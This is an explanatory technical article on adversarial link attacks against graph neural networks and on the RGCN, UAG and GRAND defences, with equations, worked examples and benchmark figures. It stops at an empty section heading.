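# Robust graph neural networks: defences built into the architecture or the training loss, and how they held up under attack

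## Graph networks and the attacks on them

A graph neural network takes as its input a graph, which consists of a set of nodes, a description of each node, and the links between them. One common use is node classification, in which the network learns from the known classes of a few nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. The usual test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on the labels of 20 papers per class, about 5% of the collection, and tested it on 1,000 others.

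The data consists of an adjacency matrix $A$ and a feature matrix $X$. $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. $X$ has one row per node, which lists that node's features. The links carry information about the classes because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. In Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora, their network reached 81.5% accuracy, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses only each paper's words and ignores the citations, reached 55.1%. On PubMed, a larger citation graph with three classes, the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%.

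### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the standard undefended network in this field. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one vector for every node at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ with an extra link from each node to itself, $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees (the number of links at each node, including the self-link), $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. For a single node $i$ the same rule reads

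$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of $i$ and $i$ itself. The sum is the aggregation step, in which a node combines the features of its neighbours. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ is the degree normalisation: it keeps the sum from growing with the number of neighbours, and it gives less weight to a neighbour that has many links of its own. Most GCNs have two layers, so a prediction depends mainly on nodes up to two links away.

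A small example shows what a single link can do. Take one layer with one feature and a weight of 1, and leave out the non-linear function. The feature is the number of words typical of theory papers minus the number typical of neural-network papers, and the network predicts "theory" when the result is positive and "neural networks" when it is negative. The target paper $t$ has the value 1. Its only neighbour $a$ has the value 2 and no other links. With self-links, both have degree 2, so the result for $t$ is

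$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\cdot 2}} = 1.5,$$

and the prediction is "theory". Now an attacker links $t$ to a neural-network paper $b$, which has the value −4 and one other link. The degrees of $t$ and $b$ both rise to 3, and the result becomes

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}} - \frac{4}{\sqrt{3\cdot 3}} \approx 0.33 + 0.82 - 1.33 = -0.18.$$

The prediction flips to "neural networks", though no word in any paper has changed. The new link added $b$'s words and diluted the evidence from $t$ and $a$. The result also depends on which paper the attacker picks. If $b$ had ten other links, its degree after the attack would be 12, its weight in the sum would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and the result would be about +0.48, so the prediction would not flip.

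Networks trained on real graphs are often this fragile. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, selected nodes of Cora that a GCN classified correctly and allowed each of six published attacks one change per node. The GCN then misclassified 26% to 32% of these nodes, depending on the attack.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph could obtain almost any prediction, so researchers limit the attacker to a budget $\Delta$, the number of links that he may add or delete. Write $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix, $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, and $y$ for the true classes. The attacker then looks for

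$$\max_{A'} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert A' - A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta .$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ grows as the predictions get worse, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. The factor 2 appears because every undirected link occupies two entries of the matrix. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so even a budget of ten changes allows about $10^{59}$ different sets of changes. That is too many to try, so every practical attack searches only a small part of them.

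Threat models differ first in when the attacker alters the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters it after training, so the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters it before training, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$ because training minimises the loss on the altered graph. This makes the maximisation much harder, since each candidate change leads to a differently trained network. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, associate evasion with graphs that gain new nodes after training, and poisoning with graphs such as Cora, where the unlabelled nodes are already present during training.

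The two kinds of attack can do different damage. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used a poisoning attack to change 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora. When they applied a GCN trained on the clean graph to the altered one, its accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached only 52%, even when tested on the clean graph, because the attack had corrupted its weights. Good results under one kind of attack are therefore weak evidence of good results under the other.

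Attacks also differ in their target. A local attack targets one node, and its budget usually depends on that node's degree. At a budget of 70%, for example, an attacker may change seven links for a node with ten neighbours. A global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set and has a single budget, typically a few per cent of all links.

The most important distinction for judging defences is between transfer and adaptive attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on a surrogate model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies the altered graph to the defended network. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence, its weights and the data, and optimises directly against it. Transfer attacks are useful because a real attacker will rarely know everything about the system, but as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, they only show how well a defence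 suppresses a narrow subset of possible changes. For example, a defence might remove links between papers with dissimilar words, because an attack on a GCN tends to add such links. It will do well against that attack, but an attacker who knows about the filter will add only links that pass it.

### Four attacks

Nettack is a local attack and the oldest of the four in general use. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) builds it on a surrogate GCN without the non-linear function between the layers, which reduces the network to $\text{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. With this model, Nettack needs little computation to find exactly how much each permitted change would move the target towards a wrong class. It makes the best change, updates the scores and repeats until the budget runs out.

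In their main experiment, Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target's degree plus two and retrained the network after each attack. Nettack, which changed both links and features in this test, reduced the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly on Cora-ML from 90% to 1%. Adding random links to nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so the choice of links matters a great deal. The attacker does not have to change the target itself. When Nettack could make changes only at five of the target's neighbours, 67% of targets were still classified correctly.

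Metattack is a global poisoning attack by Zügner and Günnemann. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and computes the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the entries of $A$ by differentiating through all the training steps. It then flips the link with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Changing 5% of the links raised the error rate of a GCN on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. About 80% of the changes were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes, as homophily would suggest. That pattern does not fully explain the damage, because a simpler attack that used all the true labels to insert random links between classes and delete random links within them raised the error only to 18.0%.

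Both methods are greedy, meaning that they choose one change at a time and never reverse it. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack lets each possible link change take any value between 0 and 1 and moves all the values together along the gradient. After each step, it projects them back so that their sum stays within the budget. Finally, it treats the values as probabilities, samples several discrete graphs and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

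PGD needs a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Such an attack on PubMed, which has under 20,000 nodes, takes around 20 gigabytes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, proposed projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which runs the same procedure on a random block of candidate links. After each step it keeps the candidates that look promising and replaces the others with new random ones, so the extra memory depends on the size of the block. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as full PGD. They used it to attack single nodes in graphs of up to 111 million nodes, and whole test sets in graphs of up to 2.5 million.

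### Why a failed attack proves little

For a given node, let $r$ be the smallest number of link changes that alters the network's prediction. An attack that succeeds with $k$ changes proves that $r \le k$. An attack that fails with $k$ changes proves nothing about $r$ beyond the sets of changes it actually tried. To show that $r > k$ one needs a certificate, a proof that no attack within a budget of $k$ can change the prediction. The same holds for accuracy over a test set:

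$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a known attack}.$$

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If a defence keeps 80% accuracy under one attack, its accuracy under the worst possible attack may be 80% or much lower, such as 20%.

Computing the true value is infeasible for most networks. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, show that deciding whether a successful attack exists within a budget is NP-complete, even for a fixed network. They say exact verification is limited to very small networks, of about three layers. Their method is faster than earlier ones, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of links the attacker may change.

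An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Geisler and colleagues traced one such failure to the loss that most global attacks maximised, the average cross-entropy over all nodes. This loss keeps growing as a misclassified node becomes more confidently wrong. On large graphs with small budgets, the attacks therefore used many of their changes on nodes that were already misclassified, and accuracy hardly moved. Switching to a loss that favours nodes near the boundary between two classes made the attacks roughly twice as strong on common datasets, which lowered the estimated robustness of the same networks. The defence itself can also make PGD stall while damaging changes still exist, if it contains a step without a useful gradient, such as a hard threshold on links.

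*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) introduced the first certificates of robustness to link changes for graph neural networks. *AGNNCert* (2025) takes a vote among predictions on many subgraphs, and a limited number of changes to the graph can affect only a limited number of those subgraphs. Unlike tests against known attacks, its guarantee covers every attack within the certified budget, including those not yet invented.

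Both bounds assume that the attack doesn't change the node's true class. This is doubtful for large local budgets, because an attacker with a budget of the degree plus two, as in the Nettack experiment, can replace all of a node's links. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined this budget on synthetic graphs from a known random model. In one setting, for 99.4% of the target nodes, at least one permitted change to the graph altered the true class. A network that keeps its old prediction in such a case is wrong, which the paper calls over-robustness. Results at budgets near or above a node's degree therefore deserve some caution.

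### The MLP baseline

An MLP computes its predictions from $X$ alone, so changes to the links in $A$ cannot affect them, and its accuracy is the same at every budget. In the worked example, a classifier that used only the target's own words would have kept the value 1 and the prediction "theory" whatever the attacker did to the links.

This makes the MLP's accuracy the minimum standard for any defence against link attacks. Anyone who suspects tampering can discard the links and train an MLP, losing only the accuracy that the links would have added. A defended network that is less accurate under attack than the MLP is therefore worse than using no graph. For the same reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues compute their summary score, the relative area under the curve (RAUC), only up to the point where the network's accuracy falls to that of the MLP.

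On Citeseer, another citation graph, Zügner and Günnemann needed to change only 5% of the links to make an undefended GCN do worse than a baseline that used the node features alone. By Kipf and Welling's figures, a GCN can lose about 26 percentage points of accuracy on Cora before it falls to the level of the MLP, but fewer than eight on PubMed. A defended network that keeps most of its accuracy on PubMed may therefore still have lost all the benefit of the links.

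An MLP no longer provides a floor once the attacker can alter features, because features are its only input. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a strong feature attack on a linearised GCN in closed form, without gradient search. It shifts every node's features in the same direction, which depends only on the network's weights, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree. On graphs with continuous features, the attack kept between 97% and 104% of its effect when they transferred it to four other architectures. Most defences were not designed for feature attacks. Of the seven that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only one came from a paper that discussed changes to features.

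### Two ambiguous names

Two of the best-known defences share their abbreviations with unrelated models. In the literature on robustness, RGCN stands for the robust GCN of Zhu and colleagues (2019), which represents nodes as Gaussian distributions. The relational GCN of Schlichtkrull and colleagues, often shortened to R-GCN, is for graphs with several types of link and does not address attacks. GRAND likewise stands for the graph random neural network of Feng and colleagues, which trains on randomly altered copies of the node features. Graph neural diffusion, also abbreviated GRAND, treats the exchange of information between nodes as a diffusion process.

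## RGCN: nodes as Gaussian distributions

RGCN is one of the oldest defences built into the network itself. In *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to make GCNs robust. They observed that attackers tend to link nodes from different communities, which makes these links look abnormal beside the rest of the graph. A GCN describes each node by a single vector, which an abnormal neighbour shifts. RGCN instead describes each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for every hidden feature. Zhu and colleagues expected attacks to raise the variances of the affected nodes, so they made the network give less weight to nodes with high variance.

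### From features to a prediction

At layer $l$, node $i$ has a vector of means $\mu_i^{(l)}$ and a vector of variances $\sigma_i^{(l)}$. (The symbol $\sigma$ stands here for the variance itself, not for its square root.) The first layer uses only the node's own features $x_i$:

$$\mu_i^{(1)} = \text{ELU}\big(x_i W_\mu^{(0)}\big), \qquad \sigma_i^{(1)} = \text{ReLU}\big(x_i W_\sigma^{(0)}\big).$$

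ELU is a relative of ReLU that lets through negative values down to −1, and ReLU keeps the variances from falling below zero. The means and the variances have separate learned weights. Each node $j$ then receives an attention weight for every hidden feature,

$$\alpha_j^{(l)} = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\sigma_j^{(l)}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly variance counts. A variance of zero gives a weight of 1, and larger variances give smaller weights. The next layer aggregates the means and variances separately:

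$$\mu_i^{(l+1)} = \text{ELU}\left(\sum_j \frac{\mu_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,W_\mu^{(l)}\right), \qquad \sigma_i^{(l+1)} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}}{d_i d_j}\,W_\sigma^{(l)}\right).$$

As in the GCN, $j$ runs over $i$ and its neighbours. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula for the means is the GCN's rule with the attention weight as an extra factor. In a sum of independent Gaussian variables with weights $w_j$, the means are weighted by $w_j$ and the variances by $w_j^2$, which gives the formula for the variances.

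Zhu and colleagues assume that the nodes' representations are independent to keep the calculation tractable, although two nodes with a common neighbour share part of their input after one aggregation. As a second approximation, they apply the learned weights and non-linear functions directly to the means and variances, because a Gaussian variable does not stay Gaussian under a non-linear function. Since $W_\sigma$ is separate from $W_\mu$, the "variance" is learned and need not equal the true spread of anything the network computes.

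In the last layer, the network draws a sample for each node,

$$z_i = \mu_i^{(L)} + r \odot \sqrt{\sigma_i^{(L)}},$$

where $r$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian, and turns $z_i$ into class probabilities. Keeping the randomness in $r$ lets gradients pass through the means and variances during training. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta_1 \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i^{(1)}, \text{diag}(\sigma_i^{(1)})\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\Big) + \beta_2\Big(\lVert W_\mu^{(0)}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_\sigma^{(0)}\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

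$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss on the labelled nodes. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a single node it equals $\tfrac12\sum_k(\sigma_k + \mu_k^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_k)$, which is smallest when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. This term therefore keeps the variances from falling to zero, which would turn the distributions into ordinary vectors. The third term, an L2 penalty, keeps the first-layer weights small. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.0005$ on all datasets.

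The amount of computation RGCN needs grows linearly with the number of nodes and links. Ngo and colleagues measured an average training time of 5.5 seconds on PubMed, compared with more than an hour for the two slowest defences they tested.

### The released code

Zhu and colleagues also published what they call a sample implementation. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this code matches the version in DeepRobust, a widely used library of graph attacks and defences, but that both differ slightly from the RGCN paper. The main difference is the order of operations. In the paper, every layer after the first applies attention, aggregates and then multiplies by the learned weights. In the code, every layer multiplies by the learned weights, then computes attention from the resulting variances, and aggregates last.

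A two-layer RGCN built from the printed equations aggregates only once, so each prediction depends on direct neighbours alone. The code aggregates twice, so its predictions also depend on nodes two links away, as in a two-layer GCN. The code also adds $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ to the variance before taking the square root in the sampling step.

Another version, in the software library GraphWar, follows the order of the released code, but it applies ReLU to the means as well and adds bias terms that the released code lacks. Results reported for RGCN can therefore come from slightly different networks.

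### The original experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested RGCN on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with 20 labels per class and ten runs per result. They compared it only with the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour but was not designed as a defence. To keep the sizes equal, they gave the GCN 32 hidden units and RGCN 16 means and 16 variances. On the clean graphs, RGCN reached 82.8% accuracy on Cora, 71.2% on Citeseer and 79.1% on PubMed. The defence did not reduce accuracy relative to the GCN, which reached 81.5%, 70.9% and 79.0%. GAT reached 83.0%, 72.5% and 79.0%.

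They then used three attacks, all limited to links:

- Random links, added before training, in numbers from 10% to 100% of the original links. This stood in for a global attack, since Zhu and colleagues knew of none that was publicly available, although they cite the Metattack paper.
- RL-S2V, a local evasion attack that learns by reinforcement learning which links to change, with up to ten changes per target.
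- Nettack as a poisoning attack, with up to five changes at the target itself or up to ten at other nodes.

RGCN was more accurate than the other two networks in every test, though the paper shows the margins only as curves. All three networks lost accuracy quickly under direct Nettack attacks.

These tests were fairly mild. The local attacks targeted test nodes with more than ten links, so five changes amounted to less than half of a target's links. Such nodes are hard to attack even without a defence. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, attacks on undefended networks fooled only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes. None of the three attacks used RGCN's own gradients. The comparison also left out an MLP, so it does not show whether the links were still useful at the larger budgets.

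Zhu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how the defence works. In the first, they plotted the average first-layer variance of the attacked nodes against the number of changes Nettack made. The variance rose on all three datasets, within a range of about 0.14 to 0.26, which they took as evidence that the variances absorb the attack. In the second, they varied $\gamma$ on Cora while adding random links, up to half the original number. Accuracy was higher with attention ($\gamma$ of 0.5, 1 or 1.5) than without it ($\gamma = 0$), and the gap widened as they added links. Too large a $\gamma$ reduced accuracy, probably because it also blocks messages along genuine links.

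### What the equations imply

This explanation can be checked against the equations, which Zhu and colleagues did not do. The results are derived from the formulas, not measured.

RGCN computes a node's new variance from the neighbours' variances, their attention weights and the degrees. The attention weights depend only on the variances, so the neighbours' means have no effect on the result. Neighbours that point to opposite classes therefore give the same variance as neighbours that agree, even though an attacker creates this kind of disagreement by linking a theory paper to a neural-network paper. To measure the disagreement, RGCN's variance would need an extra term for the spread of the neighbours' means.

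Extra links tend to lower the variance. If a node and its neighbours all have variance $s$ and degree $d$, the aggregated variance is $s\alpha^2/d$, which shrinks as $d$ grows, just as the average of many independent measurements is more precise than a single one.

In the earlier GCN example with three papers, the target $t$ has the value 1, its genuine neighbour $a$ has 2, and the attacker adds a link to $b$, which has −4. Here these values are the means, every paper has a variance of 0.1, $\gamma = 1$, and the learned weights and non-linear functions are again left out. All three papers then get the same attention weight, $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. The mean for $t$ is $0.905 \times 1.5 \approx 1.36$ before the attack and $0.905 \times (-0.18) \approx -0.17$ after it, so the prediction flips as it did in the GCN. The aggregated variance of $t$ falls from 0.041 to 0.032, so by this measure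 the prediction has become more certain.

Attention helps only if $b$ has a higher variance than the others. With a variance of 2, its weight would drop to $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and the mean for $t$ would be about +0.86. The flip in this example is narrow, so a variance of 0.25 would be just enough to prevent it. If $b$ had the value −8, preventing the flip would require a variance of about 0.94.

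In the first layer, however, the variance of $b$ depends only on the words in $b$, so it is the same before and after a link attack and the same for every paper linked to $b$. In such an attack, $b$ is usually an ordinary paper with genuine neighbours, and reducing its weight weakens the genuine links as much as the hostile one. An attacker who knows the variances can also choose a paper with low variance. The second attention step in the released code does respond to links, because it uses variances the network has already aggregated, but those still depend only on other variances and on degrees.

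The plotted variances, which seem to contradict all this, rose because Zhu and colleagues retrained the network after each Nettack attack, and this changed the weights $W_\sigma^{(0)}$. The plot shows first-layer variance, which by the first equation depends only on those weights and a node's features, and the attack changed only links. Under an evasion attack on links, the weights would stay fixed and the curve would be flat.

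The extra aggregation in the released code does not change this conclusion. With $\gamma = 1$, the product $\sigma e^{-2\sigma}$ never exceeds 0.184, and for targets with more than ten links the degree normalisation brings the aggregated sum below 0.092. The plotted values of 0.14 and above are too high to be aggregated variances, so they must come from the step before aggregation.

Retraining could raise the variance of an attacked node $t$ as a defence in one case, when the attacker links $t$ to a labelled paper $u$ of another class. The features of $t$ then disturb the prediction for $u$, and training can repair it by raising the variance of $t$, which weakens the message from $t$ to $u$. This protects $u$ but not $t$, and it requires $u$ to have a label, which few papers in Cora do. The plot has no second curve for nodes that the attacker left alone, so it cannot show whether retraining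 raised the variances of attacked nodes in particular or of all nodes.

The rise is also small. Average variances of 0.14 and 0.26 give attention weights of about 0.87 and 0.77. The rise slightly harms the target itself, because the attention weight also applies to the node's own features. If the variance of $t$ in the example goes from 0.1 to 0.26 while the others stay at 0.1, the mean of $t$ after the attack moves from −0.17 to −0.21, further towards the wrong class.

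The gain from $\gamma > 0$ in the experiment with random links may still be real. Attention applies a learned filter to each node's own features, and training can adjust this filter to suppress hidden features that carry little information about the class. This could make the network less sensitive to random links without detecting any of them as hostile.

### Attacking RGCN directly

An attacker can compute useful gradients through RGCN with respect to the graph's links, because the exponential in the attention weights is smooth, the network removes no links with a hard threshold, and the links enter the aggregation exactly as they do in a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a plain gradient attack on the defended network was therefore enough, without replacing any part of the network. By comparison, their first working attack on SVD-GCN, a defence that uses a simplified version of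 the graph, took them about three days.

Only the poisoning attacks needed an adjustment. They used Metattack and their own Meta-PGD, which applies projected gradient descent to gradients taken through the whole training run. For both attacks, they raised the constant $\epsilon$ in the sampling step from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ for numerical stability. This probably helps because the derivative of $\sqrt{\sigma+\epsilon}$ at $\sigma = 0$ is $1/(2\sqrt\epsilon)$, which is 5,000 for the original constant and 5 for the larger one. An attack that differentiates through many training steps multiplies such factors together, and the result can easily overflow. They used the larger constant only to find the harmful links; their method measures the damage on the unmodified defence.

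They also tuned RGCN for robustness against these attacks. The tuned version has 32 hidden units instead of 16, no dropout (the random omission of units during training) and an L2 penalty 20 times as large, while $\gamma$ and the KL weight keep their original values. Even so, RGCN was not one of the two defences they singled out for keeping some advantage over a GCN.

### Uncertainty from the graph: UAG

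In *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) objected that RGCN's variances don't capture uncertainty in its learned weights or uncertainty that comes from the links. Their network, UAG, tries to fill this gap by estimating two kinds of uncertainty for every node.

UAG estimates model uncertainty, which concerns the learned weights, by running a two-layer GCN several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measuring how much the predictions for a node vary. To estimate data uncertainty, which concerns the graph, it uses a second GCN to predict the node's diversity, meaning the number of different classes among the nodes near it. Feng and colleagues had observed that attacks usually raise this number and that accuracy falls as it grows. Diversity depends directly on whether a node's neighbours disagree,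 which RGCN's variance formula leaves out.

A third network makes the predictions. For each kind of uncertainty $U$, it gives node $u$ the attention

$$\text{Att}(u) = \exp(-\zeta\,U_u), \qquad \zeta = a\,\exp\big(-b\cdot\text{Range}(U)\big),$$

where Range is the distance between the first and third quartiles of $U$ over all nodes, and $a = 15$ and $b = 2.5$ are fixed settings. It keeps the lower of the two attention values for each node. A link between $u$ and $v$ then gets the weight $\min(\text{Att}(u), \text{Att}(v))$, so a high uncertainty at either end weakens it.

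This formula protects the neighbours of an attacked node better than the node itself. Suppose the attack makes $t$ the most uncertain node in its neighbourhood, with an attention of 0.1. All of $t$'s links and the term for its own features then get the weight 0.1, so the hostile neighbour keeps the same share of the sum, and the prediction in the worked example would still flip. The formula helps $t$ only if the hostile neighbour is more uncertain than $t$.

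Feng and colleagues compared UAG with RGCN, GCN and GAT on the same three citation graphs, under random links, Metattack and DICE. DICE is a simple attack that deletes links within classes and adds links between them. UAG was the most accurate under all three attacks. RGCN clearly beat GCN and GAT under random links on Cora and Citeseer, but lost much of its accuracy under DICE. This fits the analysis of RGCN's formulas, since DICE makes neighbours disagree and RGCN's variances do not reflect that disagreement. The tests did not include an attack designed against UAG. UAG's training also takes node diversity from the clean graph, which a defender does not have after a poisoning attack.

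### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ngo and colleagues included RGCN in their 2026 benchmark under the name RobustGCN. They described it as the weakest defence on the three citation graphs, where attacks fooled it on an average of 28.8% of targets with one change and 55.6% with five. These were transfer attacks, so they did this much damage without being tailored to RGCN.

RGCN's results are easier to judge next to those of the undefended GCN. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one change, averaged over the benchmark's seven attacks.

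| Graph | GCN, evasion | RGCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | RGCN, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Citeseer | 25.4 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| PubMed | 30.6 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Squirrel | 38.9 | 26.3 | 41.6 | 33.7 |
| Chameleon | 36.9 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 31.6 |

The defence made practically no difference on Cora and PubMed and helped a little on Citeseer. It helped more on Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. Ngo and colleagues attribute RGCN's steady results there to its weaker reliance on homophily. The averages for these two graphs cover attacks that differed greatly in effect. On Squirrel, a single change by Nettack in the evasion setting fooled the GCN on 1.9% of the targets, while one by PR-BCD fooled it on 69.9%.

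The settings in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark may have hurt RGCN's performance by largely disabling its attention. They used $\gamma = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5$, which halves the effect of variance on attention and makes the KL penalty 2,000 times as heavy as in the original paper. A penalty this heavy pushes every variance towards 1, where all nodes get the same attention weight of about 0.61.

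The random initial weights are another source of variation. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also tested their effect on RGCN, using the PGD, Metattack and DICE attacks on the Cora, Citeseer and ACM graphs. Ngo and colleagues cite this work for the finding that different initialization schemes can lead to noticeably different robustness, but they kept each model's default scheme to save computation.

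## GRAND: random feature dropping and a consistency loss

Unlike RGCN, which changes how a node combines its neighbours' features, GRAND mostly changes how the network is trained. In *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted above all to raise accuracy when few nodes have labels. (This Feng is not the one who proposed UAG.) They hoped to ease three problems: poor robustness, overfitting to the few labels, and over-smoothing, in which many rounds of aggregation make the features of different nodes nearly indistinguishable.

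The GRAND paper argues that a GCN passes messages along the same links at every training step, so each node comes to depend on particular neighbours and is vulnerable to noise and attacks. GRAND drops the features of random nodes during training, which should reduce the dependence on any one neighbour.

### Random copies of the features

Each training step begins with an operation called DropNode. For every node $j$, GRAND draws a random number $\epsilon_j$, which is 0 with probability $\delta$ and 1 otherwise, and replaces the node's features $x_j$ with

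$$\tilde x_j = \frac{\epsilon_j}{1-\delta}\,x_j .$$

Ordinary dropout deletes single entries of the feature matrix, whereas DropNode deletes all the features of a node. The node keeps its links and still passes on what it receives from others. Dividing the remaining features by $1-\delta$ keeps each feature's expected value unchanged. Feng and colleagues always set $\delta = 0.5$, so each copy drops the features of about half the nodes and doubles the rest.

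GRAND then spreads the remaining features over the graph:

$$\bar X = \bar A\,\tilde X, \qquad \bar A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^k .$$

$\hat A$ is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix. The $k=0$ term contains each node's own features, the $k=1$ term contains the result of one aggregation step, and so on up to $K$ steps. None of these steps has learned weights. A node whose own features are missing gets a rough substitute from its neighbours, but this works only if they resemble it. Feng and colleagues therefore warn that GRAND may fail on graphs with little homophily.

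Hiding node $j$'s features has the same effect as setting column $j$ of $\bar A$ to zero, so *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) groups DropNode with DropEdge, which deletes random links, and DropAgg, which stops random nodes from receiving messages.

GRAND makes $S$ such copies in every training step, each with new random draws, and feeds them through the same two-layer MLP to get class probabilities $Z^{(1)},\dots,Z^{(S)}$ for every node. After training, GRAND drops no features and predicts with $\text{MLP}(\bar A X)$.

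The number of steps $K$ changes an attack's effect even before training. In the earlier example, the target paper $t$ has the value 1, its neighbour $a$ has 2, and the attacker links $t$ to $b$, which has −4. Suppose that $b$'s other neighbour also has −4 and no further links. With $K=1$, the score of $t$ is the average of its own value and the result of one aggregation step. This score is 1.25 before the attack and $(1-0.18)/2 \approx 0.41$ after it, so the prediction stays "theory", although it flipped in the GCN. The score after the attack is 0.15 with $K=2$, −0.05 with $K=3$, and −0.62 with $K=8$, which Feng and colleagues chose for Cora.

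The $k=0$ term gives a node's own features a weight of at least $1/(K+1)$, however the attacker changes the links. A larger $K$ lowers this minimum and mixes in features from more of the nodes around the hostile paper.

### The two losses

The supervised loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, averaged over the $S$ copies. The consistency loss covers all nodes, so it can also learn from the many that have no label. For each node $i$, GRAND first averages the predictions over the copies, $\bar Z_i = \frac1S\sum_s Z_i^{(s)}$. It then sharpens this average into a guessed label:

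$$\bar Z'_{ij} = \frac{\bar Z_{ij}^{1/T}}{\sum_c \bar Z_{ic}^{1/T}} .$$

Here $j$ and $c$ run over the classes. The temperature $T$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value pushes the guess closer to certainty. The loss is the squared distance between this guess and each copy's prediction:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}} = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i \big\lVert \bar Z'_i - Z_i^{(s)}\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}} .$$

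For example, suppose two copies predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2) for a node. Their average is (0.7, 0.3). With $T=0.5$, sharpening squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about (0.845, 0.155). The two predictions' squared distances from this guess are 0.120 and 0.004, so the node's loss is their average, about 0.062.

Only a third of this loss comes from disagreement between the copies. Without sharpening, the guess would be (0.7, 0.3) and the loss 0.02. The other 0.042 is the distance from the average to the sharpened guess, so it would remain even if both copies predicted (0.7, 0.3). The consistency loss therefore rewards confidence as well as agreement between copies.

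### What the loss discourages

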